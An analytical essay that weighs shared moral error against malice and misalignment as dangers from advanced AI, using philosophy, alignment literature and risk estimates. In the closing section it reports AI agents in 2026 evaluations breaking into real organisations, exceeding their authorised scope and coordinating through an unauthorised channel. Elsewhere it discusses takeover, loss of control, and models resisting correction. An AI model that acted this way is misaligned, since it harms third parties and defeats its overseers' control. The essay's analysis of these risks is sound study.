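# Whether shared moral error is a greater danger from advanced AI than malice or misalignment

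## The three dangers and what "greater" means

Debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outdo people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Such systems could cause a catastrophe through malice, if people use them to harm or seize power over others, or through misalignment, if the systems pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. A less familiar danger is shared moral error, in which the systems work exactly as intended for people who mean no harm, but still do enormous damage because nearly everyone holds a moral belief that is wrong. Whether shared moral error could be the greatest of the three dangers depends on what each term covers and what "greater" means.

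Shared moral error fits poorly into the usual classifications of AI risk, including the one in Google DeepMind's safety plan for AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort severe harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is. Where there is no adversary, the harm may be a mistake, meaning that the system did not know its outputs would have consequences its developer did not intend. It may also be a structural risk, which arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and which no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented. Shared moral error is not a mistake in this sense, since the developer does intend the outcome. It comes closest to structural risk, because correcting one person or one system leaves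 the shared belief in place. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They also say that their four categories can overlap and do not cover every risk.

### Two questions that separate the dangers

A shared moral error is a mistaken moral belief so common in a society that people do not recognise the harm it causes as harm. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses the related but stricter concept of a moral catastrophe, which is serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that is large in scale and for which many members of society share responsibility. The error can lie in how people interpret a value they all sincerely profess. For example, *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*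 (2024) includes a remark by the philosopher Kathinka Evers that people are very good at interpreting "human dignity" so that only a certain ethnic group has it.

The danger is misalignment if the AI system does not do what its controllers want. In the other two cases, the system does what they want and the result is harmful. The danger is malice if the controllers know that the result is harmful, and shared moral error if neither they nor almost anyone else can see the harm.

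Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer who turns its own system on the public. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take a wider view, in which any group with a near-monopoly on obedient AGI could take control of humanity if it chose to. The wider view suits the comparison better, so "controller" here means whoever in fact directs the system, whether a hacker, a company or a government.

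Suppose that a future society runs billions of digital minds, beings that exist on computers and are conscious or matter morally for some other reason. They live in misery and work without rest, and someone deletes them when the job ends. In one version, a tyrant has ordered this, knowing what it is like for them. In a second, an AI system has taken over the data centres against its developers' wishes and uses the minds as labour for a goal that nobody gave it. In a third, companies own the minds as they own any software, the law allows it, customers are happy, and the AI systems that manage the work follow their instructions exactly. Nearly everyone in this version believes that such minds do not matter morally. The minds fare equally badly in all three versions, but the tyrant has enemies and the developers want to stop their system, whereas in the third version nobody with any power sees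 a reason to intervene.

MacAskill (2025) takes the last version seriously in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. He and Moorhouse add that the loss could be grave even if digital minds don't suffer. The minds might live much worse lives than they could have, or owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving digital minds more rights is not automatically safe either. If society gives them full voting rights and they multiply faster than people do, they will soon control how society is run. On moral views that give special weight to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then be lost.

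Real cases will often be mixed. When a dictator deliberately seizes power, that is malicious use, but he may believe his aims are good even though most of his subjects recognise them as harmful. His moral error is private, and the case belongs with malice as long as people outside his circle can see the harm. If the population comes to share his belief, the same regime becomes a case of shared error.

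Indifference is harder to classify. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that future decision-makers might hold the right beliefs about digital minds and still not care. Under the two questions, such people count as malicious because they know what they are doing, though "malice" is an odd word for someone who bears no ill will. Malice can also combine with the other two dangers. If shared error keeps the law from counting digital minds as victims, a sadist can torment them openly. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

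### Intent alignment and moral alignment

Much of the research on misalignment aims at what Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls intent alignment. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use much the same definition, and they separate this technical matter from the ethical question of which goals and values an AI should have. Moral alignment, which belongs to the ethical question, means that a system acts on values that are in fact good, whatever its controllers want.

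Intent alignment and moral alignment can conflict. An intent-aligned system would manage the digital minds as their owners wish, while a morally aligned one would refuse, and its owners would call it misaligned. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes a model that has learned in training to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. A developer who shares the general moral error would think that a system that had recognized the error fit this definition.

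Success at intent alignment therefore does not reduce the danger from shared moral error, and may even be a precondition for its worst harms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that nobody can use a disobedient AGI to carry out a plan for domination, so better alignment may raise the risk of misuse. Similarly, a society with mistaken values can impose them through AI only if the AI does as it is told.

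An exception arises if controllers want the system to do what is right even where they are wrong. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), considers an agent instructed to "do what is best for everyone". An intent-aligned system would have to work out what is best, and it might reach conclusions that its controllers dislike. But the controllers would have to give that instruction and accept the answer, and people who see no harm in what they do have little reason to give it. Gabriel concludes that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however well an AI follows them.

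*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that blind obedience can cause harm even when the operator intends none. It proposes aligning AI with "human values" instead of one operator's instructions, by eliciting values from a population and reconciling them into a training target, the "moral graph". This should help against a single bad operator, but it gives much less protection against an error that the whole population shares, unless reconciling the values happens to expose it.

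Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, is closer to an attempt at moral alignment. Anthropic wants the models to have good values, meaning genuine care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of "correct" answers. For now, however, it ranks human oversight above ethics, even where Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training may produce a model with harmful values that people need to correct. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not undermine the people who oversee it. This is a sensible guard against misalignment, but if the overseers share a moral error, they could retrain a model that had the better view, and the model would not resist. Anthropic concedes that parts of its current thinking may later look "deeply wrong".

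### What makes a moral belief an error

Talk of moral error seems to assume that there is something to be wrong about. Moral realists believe there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, a society that dismisses the suffering of digital minds has a false belief, much as it would if it thought the sun circled the earth. Williams writes explicitly for fellow realists. He imagines Nazis who sincerely believed they were improving the human condition, and argues that their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but their lives would still be moral failures. He accepts that relativists would disagree, and that some realists would excuse every innocent mistake.

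MacAskill thinks that anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts, can share the worry. Instead of the correct moral view, they can speak of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. On this reading, a society is wrong about digital minds if its members don't care about them but would if they were better informed and had thought the matter through.

The most developed version of this idea comes from quasi-realism, a position that Simon Blackburn made famous. Quasi-realists take moral judgements to express attitudes, and try to explain why people can still sensibly talk as if there were moral facts. Michael Ridge sets out their account of doubt in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015). On this account, someone who says "I believe this, but I might be mistaken" worries that he would give the belief up if he improved in some way. Andy Egan,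 in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that the account fails for beliefs so basic that their holder would not give them up after any change he would count as an improvement. Quasi-realism then implies that he cannot be wrong about these beliefs, though other people can be wrong about theirs.

How much we should fear shared moral error depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If it is, a civilisation could reflect for a thousand years, reach agreement, and still be wrong about digital minds. For an anti-realist, a moral belief that survives all the reflection its holders would endorse is not mistaken by their standards. It is mistaken only by the standards of someone who would reach a different conclusion on reflection, so the anti-realist has to say whose reflection counts.

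A separate objection is that many "moral" errors are really factual ones. A society could accept that needless suffering is wrong and still torment billions of digital minds because it mistakenly believes that software feels nothing. Williams replies that the source of the mistake does not matter. He compares an anti-Semite who thought genocide was a just punishment for rejecting Jesus with one who thought that all Jews belonged to a conspiracy against civilisation. He says both were engaged in the same catastrophic project.

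That seems right about the outcome, and perhaps about the guilt, but it is less convincing about the cure. Evidence can in principle overturn a false belief about which systems are conscious, but no experiment will show how heavily a program's pain should weigh against its owner's convenience. The two kinds of mistake also reinforce each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that motivated thinking, helped by AI advisers with biased training, could lead people to the convenient conclusion that digital minds are mere tools. Evidence alone may not change a factual belief that people hold because it suits them.

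When comparing dangers, it makes sense to include errors with either cause, provided that people do not recognise the resulting harm as harm. This excludes ordinary accidents, such as an example from Shah and colleagues in which an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Everybody can tell that something has gone wrong when the lights go out.

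### Three senses of "greater"

One danger may be greater than another because it is more probable, because it would do more damage if it happened, or because the next unit of effort, say a year of a researcher's time, would do more good there. A danger can easily be greater in one of these senses and smaller in another. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of happening and would destroy a tenth of the future's value, while a second has a 5% chance and would destroy all of it. The first is ten times as probable and the second would do ten times as much damage, so the expected loss is 5% of the future's value in both cases. If *p* is the probability, *L* the loss, and *r* the fraction of the expected loss that one more unit of effort removes, that unit prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* × *r*. Two dangers with the same expected loss can differ greatly in *r*.

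Comparing the probabilities of two dangers shows which is greater only if they are similarly severe. If Williams is right, present societies are very likely making some serious moral mistake, and a takeover by misaligned AI is much less certain. But many of those mistakes would do far less damage than a takeover. The dangers also depend on one another. Shared error can act through AI only if people keep control of AI, so anyone who thinks a takeover very likely must think it unlikely that shared error will ruin the future through AI.

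How large a danger is depends on what counts as a loss. Williams is concerned with wrongs that a society commits. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use the term "moral catastrophe", but they mainly mean a loss of value, and they do not require that responsibility for it be widespread. In their sense, a peaceful and contented civilisation could be a catastrophe just because it fell far short of what it might have been, whereas Williams would count it as one only if falling short broke a serious obligation.

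MacAskill compares working to prevent near-term catastrophes, such as extinction or AI takeover, with working to improve the futures in which humanity avoids them. He judges the second aim larger in scale and more neglected, but probably less tractable, meaning that the same amount of work achieves less. He calls this the strongest argument against his own view, and claims only that the two aims are "in the same ballpark" of priority. His comparison only partly matches the division into malice, misalignment and shared error, because he counts the concentration of power among a few people as something that could spoil a future in which humanity survives. Someone could therefore accept his whole case and still think that malice will do more damage to such a future than shared error.

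## The case for shared moral error

The case for ranking shared moral error above malice and misalignment starts from the possibility that societies are already doing something terrible without knowing it. If they are, AI that serves them faithfully will help them do more of it. Williams gives two arguments, which he calls the Inductive Worry and the Disjunctive Worry, that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing such a wrong. Neither argument shows which wrong it is.

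### The inductive and disjunctive arguments

The Inductive Worry rests on history. Crusaders and inquisitors tortured and killed for a God they called just, colonial soldiers took pride in spreading civilisation, and men in patriarchal societies have stoned wives and daughters to death in the name of honour. Williams doubts that so many people were only pretending to care about justice and honour, so he concludes that people can have horrific moral blind spots. He then challenges the reader to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or birth, launch needless wars, and approve of torture. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are right, his generation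 is the first to see them as common sense. He finds that hard to believe, because he thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

Williams admits that he is no historian and that much of this is his own impression. His argument may also look circular because it judges the past by present values, but its conclusion holds even if those values are badly wrong. The Romans may not have been badly wrong in that case, but present societies would be wrong about slavery and crucifixion, which is itself a serious moral error. A stronger objection is that history cannot show how many errors remain or how bad they are, and societies that no longer keep slaves have already corrected one of the largest. The record gives good reason to think that we are doing something seriously wrong, but much weaker reason to think that it is as bad as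 slavery.

Williams argues for the Disjunctive Worry without relying on historical evidence. He asks readers to imagine that every political cause they support has triumphed. He thinks even this society would probably be committing a catastrophe, because there are so many separate ways to victimise a million people a year or do something comparably bad. A society could be wrong about which beings matter morally, what harms them, how binding promises are, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to punish, or what it owes the distant poor and future generations.

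Suppose a society faces ten such questions and has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. If the questions are independent, the chance of answering all ten correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one error. Williams's example uses 15 propositions, each believed with 95% confidence, which gives about a 46% chance that all of them are true. A person can therefore be confident in each policy and still expect one of them to be catastrophic.

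Moral questions are rarely independent, however. A society that wrongly thinks only humans matter will be wrong about farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds. In the extreme case, one underlying belief settles all ten answers, so the society has a 90% chance of getting them all right and a 10% chance of getting them all wrong. The chance of at least one error falls from 65% to 10%. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, so a common cause makes error rarer but much worse when it happens.

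Williams stresses that dependence between errors can also raise the chance that at least one is happening. A country cannot punish the same criminals both far too harshly and far too leniently, and when errors exclude one another, their probabilities add up. Ten mutually exclusive errors with a 10% chance each would make it certain that one of them was happening. He gives abortion as an example of a question on which a society could err seriously in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States tolerates about a million killings a year. If they have no moral significance, American culture may be pressing a similar number of women to carry accidental pregnancies to term for no good reason. Depending on how the questions are connected, the chance of at least one error in the ten-question example could be anything from 10% to 100%.

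The argument also works only if each error would be a catastrophe, and someone who is 90% sure that a policy is right can be much surer that it isn't catastrophic. One of Williams's examples is divorce. More than 800,000 American couples a year break a solemn promise to stay together, which would be a catastrophe if keeping promises mattered about as much as not harming people. Many readers would put the chance that it does far below 5%. If a society has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each of ten independent questions, its chance of avoiding it on all of them is about 90%.

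Williams calls his figures conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some items are far more likely than 5%. The treatment of pigs may be one of those items. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as wrong as killing a million people. A few candidates like this support the argument better than a long list that includes weaker ones such as divorce.

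### Why AI would raise the stakes

Neither argument depends on computers, but advanced AI matters because it would give a mistaken society far more power. Williams warns that technical knowledge without moral wisdom can do serious harm, and asks what would have happened if Genghis Khan had known how to build nuclear missiles. A society with AGI and the resources of space could mistreat vastly more beings than a society confined to one planet that made the same moral mistake.

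AI would also replace people who might refuse to take part. Even a policy that nearly everyone accepts needs guards, clerks or slaughterhouse workers to carry it out, and they see the results first-hand. A few of them resign, leak documents or change their minds in public. If an intent-aligned system runs the farm or the data centre, nobody has to be there. Human dissent was never a strong safeguard, since most workers share their society's beliefs, but without it a society has one less way to find out that something is wrong. Developers can train a system to decline some tasks, as Anthropic does with Claude, but it will tend to decline only what its training taught it to see as wrong.

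The people who train and judge these systems may share the error too. Suppose that five reviewers check whether a system's conduct is wrong, and each misses a real wrong 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it in about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). If one shared belief causes every miss, all five miss it in 20% of cases, which is more than 600 times as often. Adding a sixth independent reviewer would cut the 0.03% to less than 0.01%, but adding one who holds the shared belief would not reduce the 20%. If the shared belief causes only a quarter of each reviewer's misses and the rest are independent, all five still miss the wrong in about 5% of cases.

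Developers increasingly use AI models as reviewers, and the models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models tended to fail on the same items, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. In the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. For human annotators, Kohli's equivalent figure was four to six votes, so the models' errors overlapped more than people's did.

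Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Picking judges from different companies hardly helped, though adding weaker models to the panel did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are accurate.

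None of these tasks tests moral judgement, and tests built this way could not reveal an error that everyone shares. Kohli counts an answer as correct if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would be counted as correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes, but if the people who supply those examples share a mistake, the check will confirm it.

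*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models absorb a society's moral views. The study showed 17 models 1,003 statements expressing speciesism, or discrimination based on species, such as a customer's delight in a pigskin jacket. On average, the models judged 86% of the statements to be speciesist but only 34% to be morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), which roughly matches how Western societies treat the two. Newer models did not consistently condemn more of the statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% wrong, while its successors 3.7 and 4 judged 19% and 21% wrong.

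Whether 34% is too low depends on whether eating meat is wrong, which people disagree about. The ranking is more informative than the total because it follows local custom so closely that it probably comes from the training text. But the models did not simply copy popular opinion, since they showed no preference for a human over an animal with equal mental capacities, and most people prefer the human. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

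### Who holds the view, and how strongly

In a 2025 draft for *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats moral error as an existential risk, meaning a threat to most of the value the future could have. He thinks that if future decision-makers act on the wrong moral view, even a reasonable one, most of that value will very likely be lost. He does not expect the problem to resolve on its own. He also thinks moral error is the most likely way for a civilisation to end up only a small fraction as good as it could have been, but he gives no probability and does not rank it against misalignment or malice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with a colleague, rejects the principle that people who care equally about all times should work only on reducing existential risk.

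Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a stronger claim in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (July 2026). He expects moral errors to destroy more of the future's value than extinction will. He draws on Williams's inductive argument and adds that atrocities matter more as their perpetrators gain power. But he gives no probabilities and doesn't estimate either loss. His claim also doesn't rank shared error above misalignment or malice, because he compares it only with extinction. He notes that a misaligned AI could disempower humanity without killing everyone, and he lists extreme concentration of power as a separate risk.

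Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, are concerned with intense suffering more than with lost value. They argue that aligning AI with society's current values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could lock those values in. They distinguish human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and they think AI safety discussions have overlooked flawed values entirely. However, their third category covers only uncontrolled AI, so it excludes the ordinary case in which owners direct an AI system and its use is legal. They put some such cases under misuse, including AI that makes factory farms more efficient and companies that create AI systems that suffer as a by-product of other goals. These cases fit shared moral error better than malice, since many of the people responsible would see no harm in their actions.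 Leighton and Veldran want more attention to suffering from all these sources, and they do not claim that flawed values are the greatest danger.

International AI policy gives some support to their complaint. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports that he and Ronen Bar reviewed intergovernmental frameworks and found that they rarely mention animals. When they do, it is usually as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem.

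### The candidate errors

The treatment of farmed animals is the most familiar candidate for a shared moral error. According to Jotautaitė and colleagues, people slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals each year, plus over 100 billion farmed fish. Bentham's Bulldog points out that treating a dog the same way would earn someone a long prison sentence. But he believes that nearly everyone opposes the suffering of farmed animals and that most people would abolish factory farms if they could. If so, factory farming is partly a failure of will, and it might end once the alternatives were cheap enough. Jotautaitė and colleagues say instead that people widely accept these practices and suppress or reinterpret the harm. Both accounts may be right, since people can dislike animal suffering in general without connecting it with the meat they eat.

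For this reason Bentham's Bulldog worries more about wild animals. Most of them live short lives that end in starvation, disease or predation, and most people want to keep nature as it is, so greater wealth alone would not change this. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), animal suffering will probably dominate the ethics of the far future if digital minds cannot suffer and animal life spreads to other worlds. The opposite error is also possible. Someone who values wild nature for its own sake would see redesigning every ecosystem for the comfort of its animals as a catastrophe.

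Society could give digital minds too few rights or too many. MacAskill suggests why giving them too few might be hard to correct. Enslaved people and women won rights partly by demanding them, but a company could design digital workers to approve of their treatment, however miserable they are, and they would then argue against their own liberation. If society instead wrongly believes that digital minds have feelings, people may accept worse lives to protect machines that have no welfare.

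Theories of wellbeing try to say what makes a life go well for whoever lives it. Hedonists care about how a life feels, preference theorists about whether people get what they want, and objective-list theorists about goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories seldom conflict over policy today, because more money, better health and more education usually improve lives on all of them. MacAskill thinks this agreement would end if a civilisation could design new kinds of mind, because the design that produces the most pleasure from a given amount of resources is unlikely to produce the most knowledge or friendship. A future full of blissful machines with no autonomy or growth could be superb according to hedonism and almost worthless according to an objective-list view.

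Mistakes in population ethics, which concerns how many beings there should be and how well off they should be, could be just as large. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If *n* beings each have wellbeing *w* and the threshold is *c*, their lives are worth *n* × (*w* − *c*). A trillion brief digital lives, each with a wellbeing of 5, would be worth plus 5 trillion on the total view, but minus 5 trillion on a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, which is worse than an empty world. A civilisation that chose the wrong view could therefore make the universe worse by filling it with contented beings.

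Bentham's Bulldog fears the opposite, that a future society will create too few lives. He says nearly all standard views in population ethics imply that creating well-off people is good, but he doubts that people in the far future will care much about creating as many as possible.

How strong the case is for calling something a shared moral error depends partly on whether it has victims. Anyone who thinks that animals or digital minds matter morally will agree that torturing them wrongs them. But when a society fails to create happy people, that failure wrongs no one who exists, and someone who thinks morality concerns only those who exist will deny that it is an error. The claim that shared error could produce suffering on a huge scale can therefore rest on the treatment of animals and digital minds alone. The claim that it could forfeit most of the future's value depends much more on population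 ethics and theories of wellbeing, on which philosophers disagree.

### Acting against an error nobody can see

People can work on a shared moral error even while most of society accepts it. A belief can be common enough to shape a whole society while a minority rejects it, and philosophers and activists have already proposed all the candidate errors above. An error that has not occurred to anyone is harder to address, because nobody can look for it the way researchers test an AI system for deception or police look for criminals.

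Williams first argues that hedging offers limited protection against moral error. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter can go vegan to be safe, but many issues have no safe side, since a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few. Hedging against one error also uses resources that could have gone towards preventing another, and nobody can hedge against a mistake they have never thought of. Doing as little as possible would not work either, because some catastrophes are failures to help, and a society that withdrew from the world would learn nothing.

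To end a moral catastrophe, a society must recognise it and then change course. Williams argues that a society can prepare for both without knowing what the catastrophe is. Recognising it takes more than philosophy. If fishing wrongly kills self-aware dolphins, for instance, a philosopher may know that killing self-aware beings is wrong, a biologist may know that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer may know how to make a safer net. The dolphins benefit only if these people talk to one another and someone persuades the fishermen or the legislature. To make it easier to change course, Williams recommends saving money for moral emergencies and writing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He contrasts these measures with the Corwin Amendment of 1861, through which Congress tried to bar the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He argues that even people who approved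 of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

A company that trained its AI systems to resist any later change to their values would repeat Congress's mistake, with a far more reliable means of enforcement.

This only partly answers the objection. Flexibility does not help with an error that nobody recognises, and people may not act on the errors they do recognise. Bentham's Bulldog observes that most people who come to believe they should stop eating meat carry on eating it. A society that can change easily can also change for the worse, and a constitution that is easy to amend would help a would-be tyrant. Faster moral learning may also require sacrifices. Williams would consider austerity, less privacy and less medical care for the old and dying if they sped it up, though he concedes that these measures might themselves be wrongs that a later generation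 has to undo.

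## The case for misalignment

The case for putting misalignment first starts with the fact that every remedy for a shared moral error assumes people can still change what their society does. Williams's emergency savings and expiring laws would be useless to a population whose AI systems no longer took instructions from anyone. A society that keeps control of its AI may one day discover and correct its moral mistakes. If it lost control, it would get whatever future the AI systems produced, even if everyone alive came to see what was wrong with it.

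### Control as a condition for correction

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) accept that today's society has moral failures that powerful AI should not carry into the future, and note that the ancient Greeks might have given such systems values that most people now find unethical. But they don't think this is a reason to stop working on ways to control AI, because the future can have value only if there is life in it, and losing control of advanced AI could lead to extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. They think people can be sure that an AI system should be safe even if they are unsure which ethics to give it.

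They also want developers to build systems that adapt as moral views improve. People should change the goals they give to AI when they identify a moral mistake, but letting those goals drift by accident would be a serious mistake. Suppose that companies have used digital minds as labour for twenty years when the public becomes convinced that the minds suffer. A new law could end the practice within days if the AI systems that manage the minds still follow instructions, but it would free none of them if an AI system had taken over the data centres.

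This shows that moral correction depends on control, but not that losing control is the greater danger. Which danger is greater also depends on how likely people are to lose control, and on what they would do with it if they kept it. If a society that keeps control has a 50% chance of correcting some terrible error, then losing control means losing a large chance of correcting it. If the chance is only 2%, control does little to protect the victims of that error, although it may still protect everyone else. The argument for putting control first is therefore strongest for people who are optimistic about moral progress.

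A further reason to put control first is that there may be little time to correct a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI catastrophe to a rocket with a gas leak, where very little time may pass between noticing the danger and the explosion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that humanity gets no second attempt with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. By contrast, a society that gets a moral question wrong for a century can often try again.

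People can also lose control of AI slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people handing over more and more tasks until they no longer have the skills to take them back. By then many users would oppose a shutdown, and some might argue that the systems have rights and that switching one off is like murder. Avoiding shared moral error could therefore conflict with keeping control. If digital minds deserve protection, a campaign that won it for them could make a dangerous one harder to stop, but a society that dismissed the idea could keep the ability to shut them down and go on mistreating them.

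### When safety and morality conflict

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI can be morally aligned and still be unsafe. If he is right, making an AI moral may not remove the need to control it. He calls an AI safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans, "and other sentient beings, perhaps". He calls it morally aligned only if it can judge nearly any action it might take by a set of rules, those rules largely guide what it does, and they have a good claim to be called moral. This standard is weaker than acting on values that are in fact good, because the rules could come from a popular moral theory that is false.

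An abusive, dishonest chatbot is immoral but quite safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who ignore its insults. An AI that aims to produce the best total outcome could be morally aligned and yet sacrifice many human test subjects. D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology need not make an AI especially safe either. Deontological theories judge actions by duties and prohibitions as well as results, and many people would expect more safety from them because they often include strong rules against harm.

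When a choice carries a serious risk of catastrophe, he would prefer a safe AI that may be immoral to a moral AI that may be unsafe. People can usually relax a safety measure later, but they cannot undo extinction. They also cannot be nearly certain that an AI is acting on the correct morality. Its designers would have to choose the right rules and instil them reliably. The AI would then have to apply those rules correctly to concrete cases and approximate them well where it could not apply them directly. If each condition has an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. There would then be almost a one in five chance that an AI proposing to end humanity on moral grounds was relying on a mistake.

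The possibility of shared moral error is a reason to put control of AI first. If a whole society can be wrong about ethics, it should hesitate to give irreversible power to a system built on its ethical beliefs.

D'Alessandro's remaining reasons are less reassuring to someone who worries about shared error. He suggests that people may have non-moral reasons to prevent their own extinction, such as the plans it would cut short, and that these might outweigh moral requirements. If moral realism is false, moral rules may have no more force than strong social conventions, but people would still have an interest in surviving. He also draws on Bernard Williams (not the Williams of the Inductive Worry), who imagined wise and fair-minded aliens concluding that this part of the universe would be better without humans. Bernard Williams thought that humans would be right to resist out of something like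 loyalty to their own kind.

But slave owners had plans, interests and loyalties too. A society that found these reasons convincing could use them to justify keeping its digital minds in service. D'Alessandro appeals to them only to oppose extreme harms such as extinction, where they are much more persuasive than as a defence of cheap labour.

Much also depends on whether safety covers all sentient beings or only humans, which his definition leaves open with a "perhaps". An AI that manages miserable digital minds for their owners is safe if only humans count, but catastrophically unsafe if all sentient beings do. Even in the second case, a society that believes the minds feel nothing will approve the AI.

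### How likely people are to lose control

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, think humans are close to certain to lose control of AI if companies continue on their present course. Their 2025 book argues that this is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI says survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

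Soares describes current AI as grown rather than crafted, which makes it hard to predict and control. MIRI adds that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful, and that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so it would be a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody can predict the details.

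However, developers do not pick a system's goals at random from all possible ones. Builders produce houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The observation about possible goals supports near-certain doom only if training gives developers very little influence over a superintelligence's goals, and researchers disagree about how much influence it gives. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98% likely.

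Leonard Dung, one of the philosophers behind *Misalignment or misuse?*, gives a more systematic argument in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. He says that by 2100 it will be practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that incentives and coordination failures mean someone will build it, and that aligning it looks like a hard technical problem. His conclusion also requires that a misaligned system would try to take power. Someone who gives each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all four at about 41%, which would be an enormous risk but is far below 98%.

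Some specialists have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if there were no further progress on alignment. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, whereas language models now discuss them fluently. But understanding human values does not guarantee good behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sociopaths can be intelligent, know what morality requires, and ignore it.

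If MIRI's estimate is right, misalignment is the greater danger on almost any view of moral error, because there are few futures in which people's values decide anything. If the probability is 5%, the case depends much more on how bad and how permanent a takeover would be.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 gave better evidence of unintended behaviour than thought experiments do. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, the company's own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

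In response, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

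These cases show that capable agents can take serious actions nobody asked for, and can do so together. They do not show that such agents would try to disempower humanity or could succeed. The agents were taking part in hacking exercises, some of which were badly set up, so human error explains part of what happened. None of the incidents became a catastrophe.

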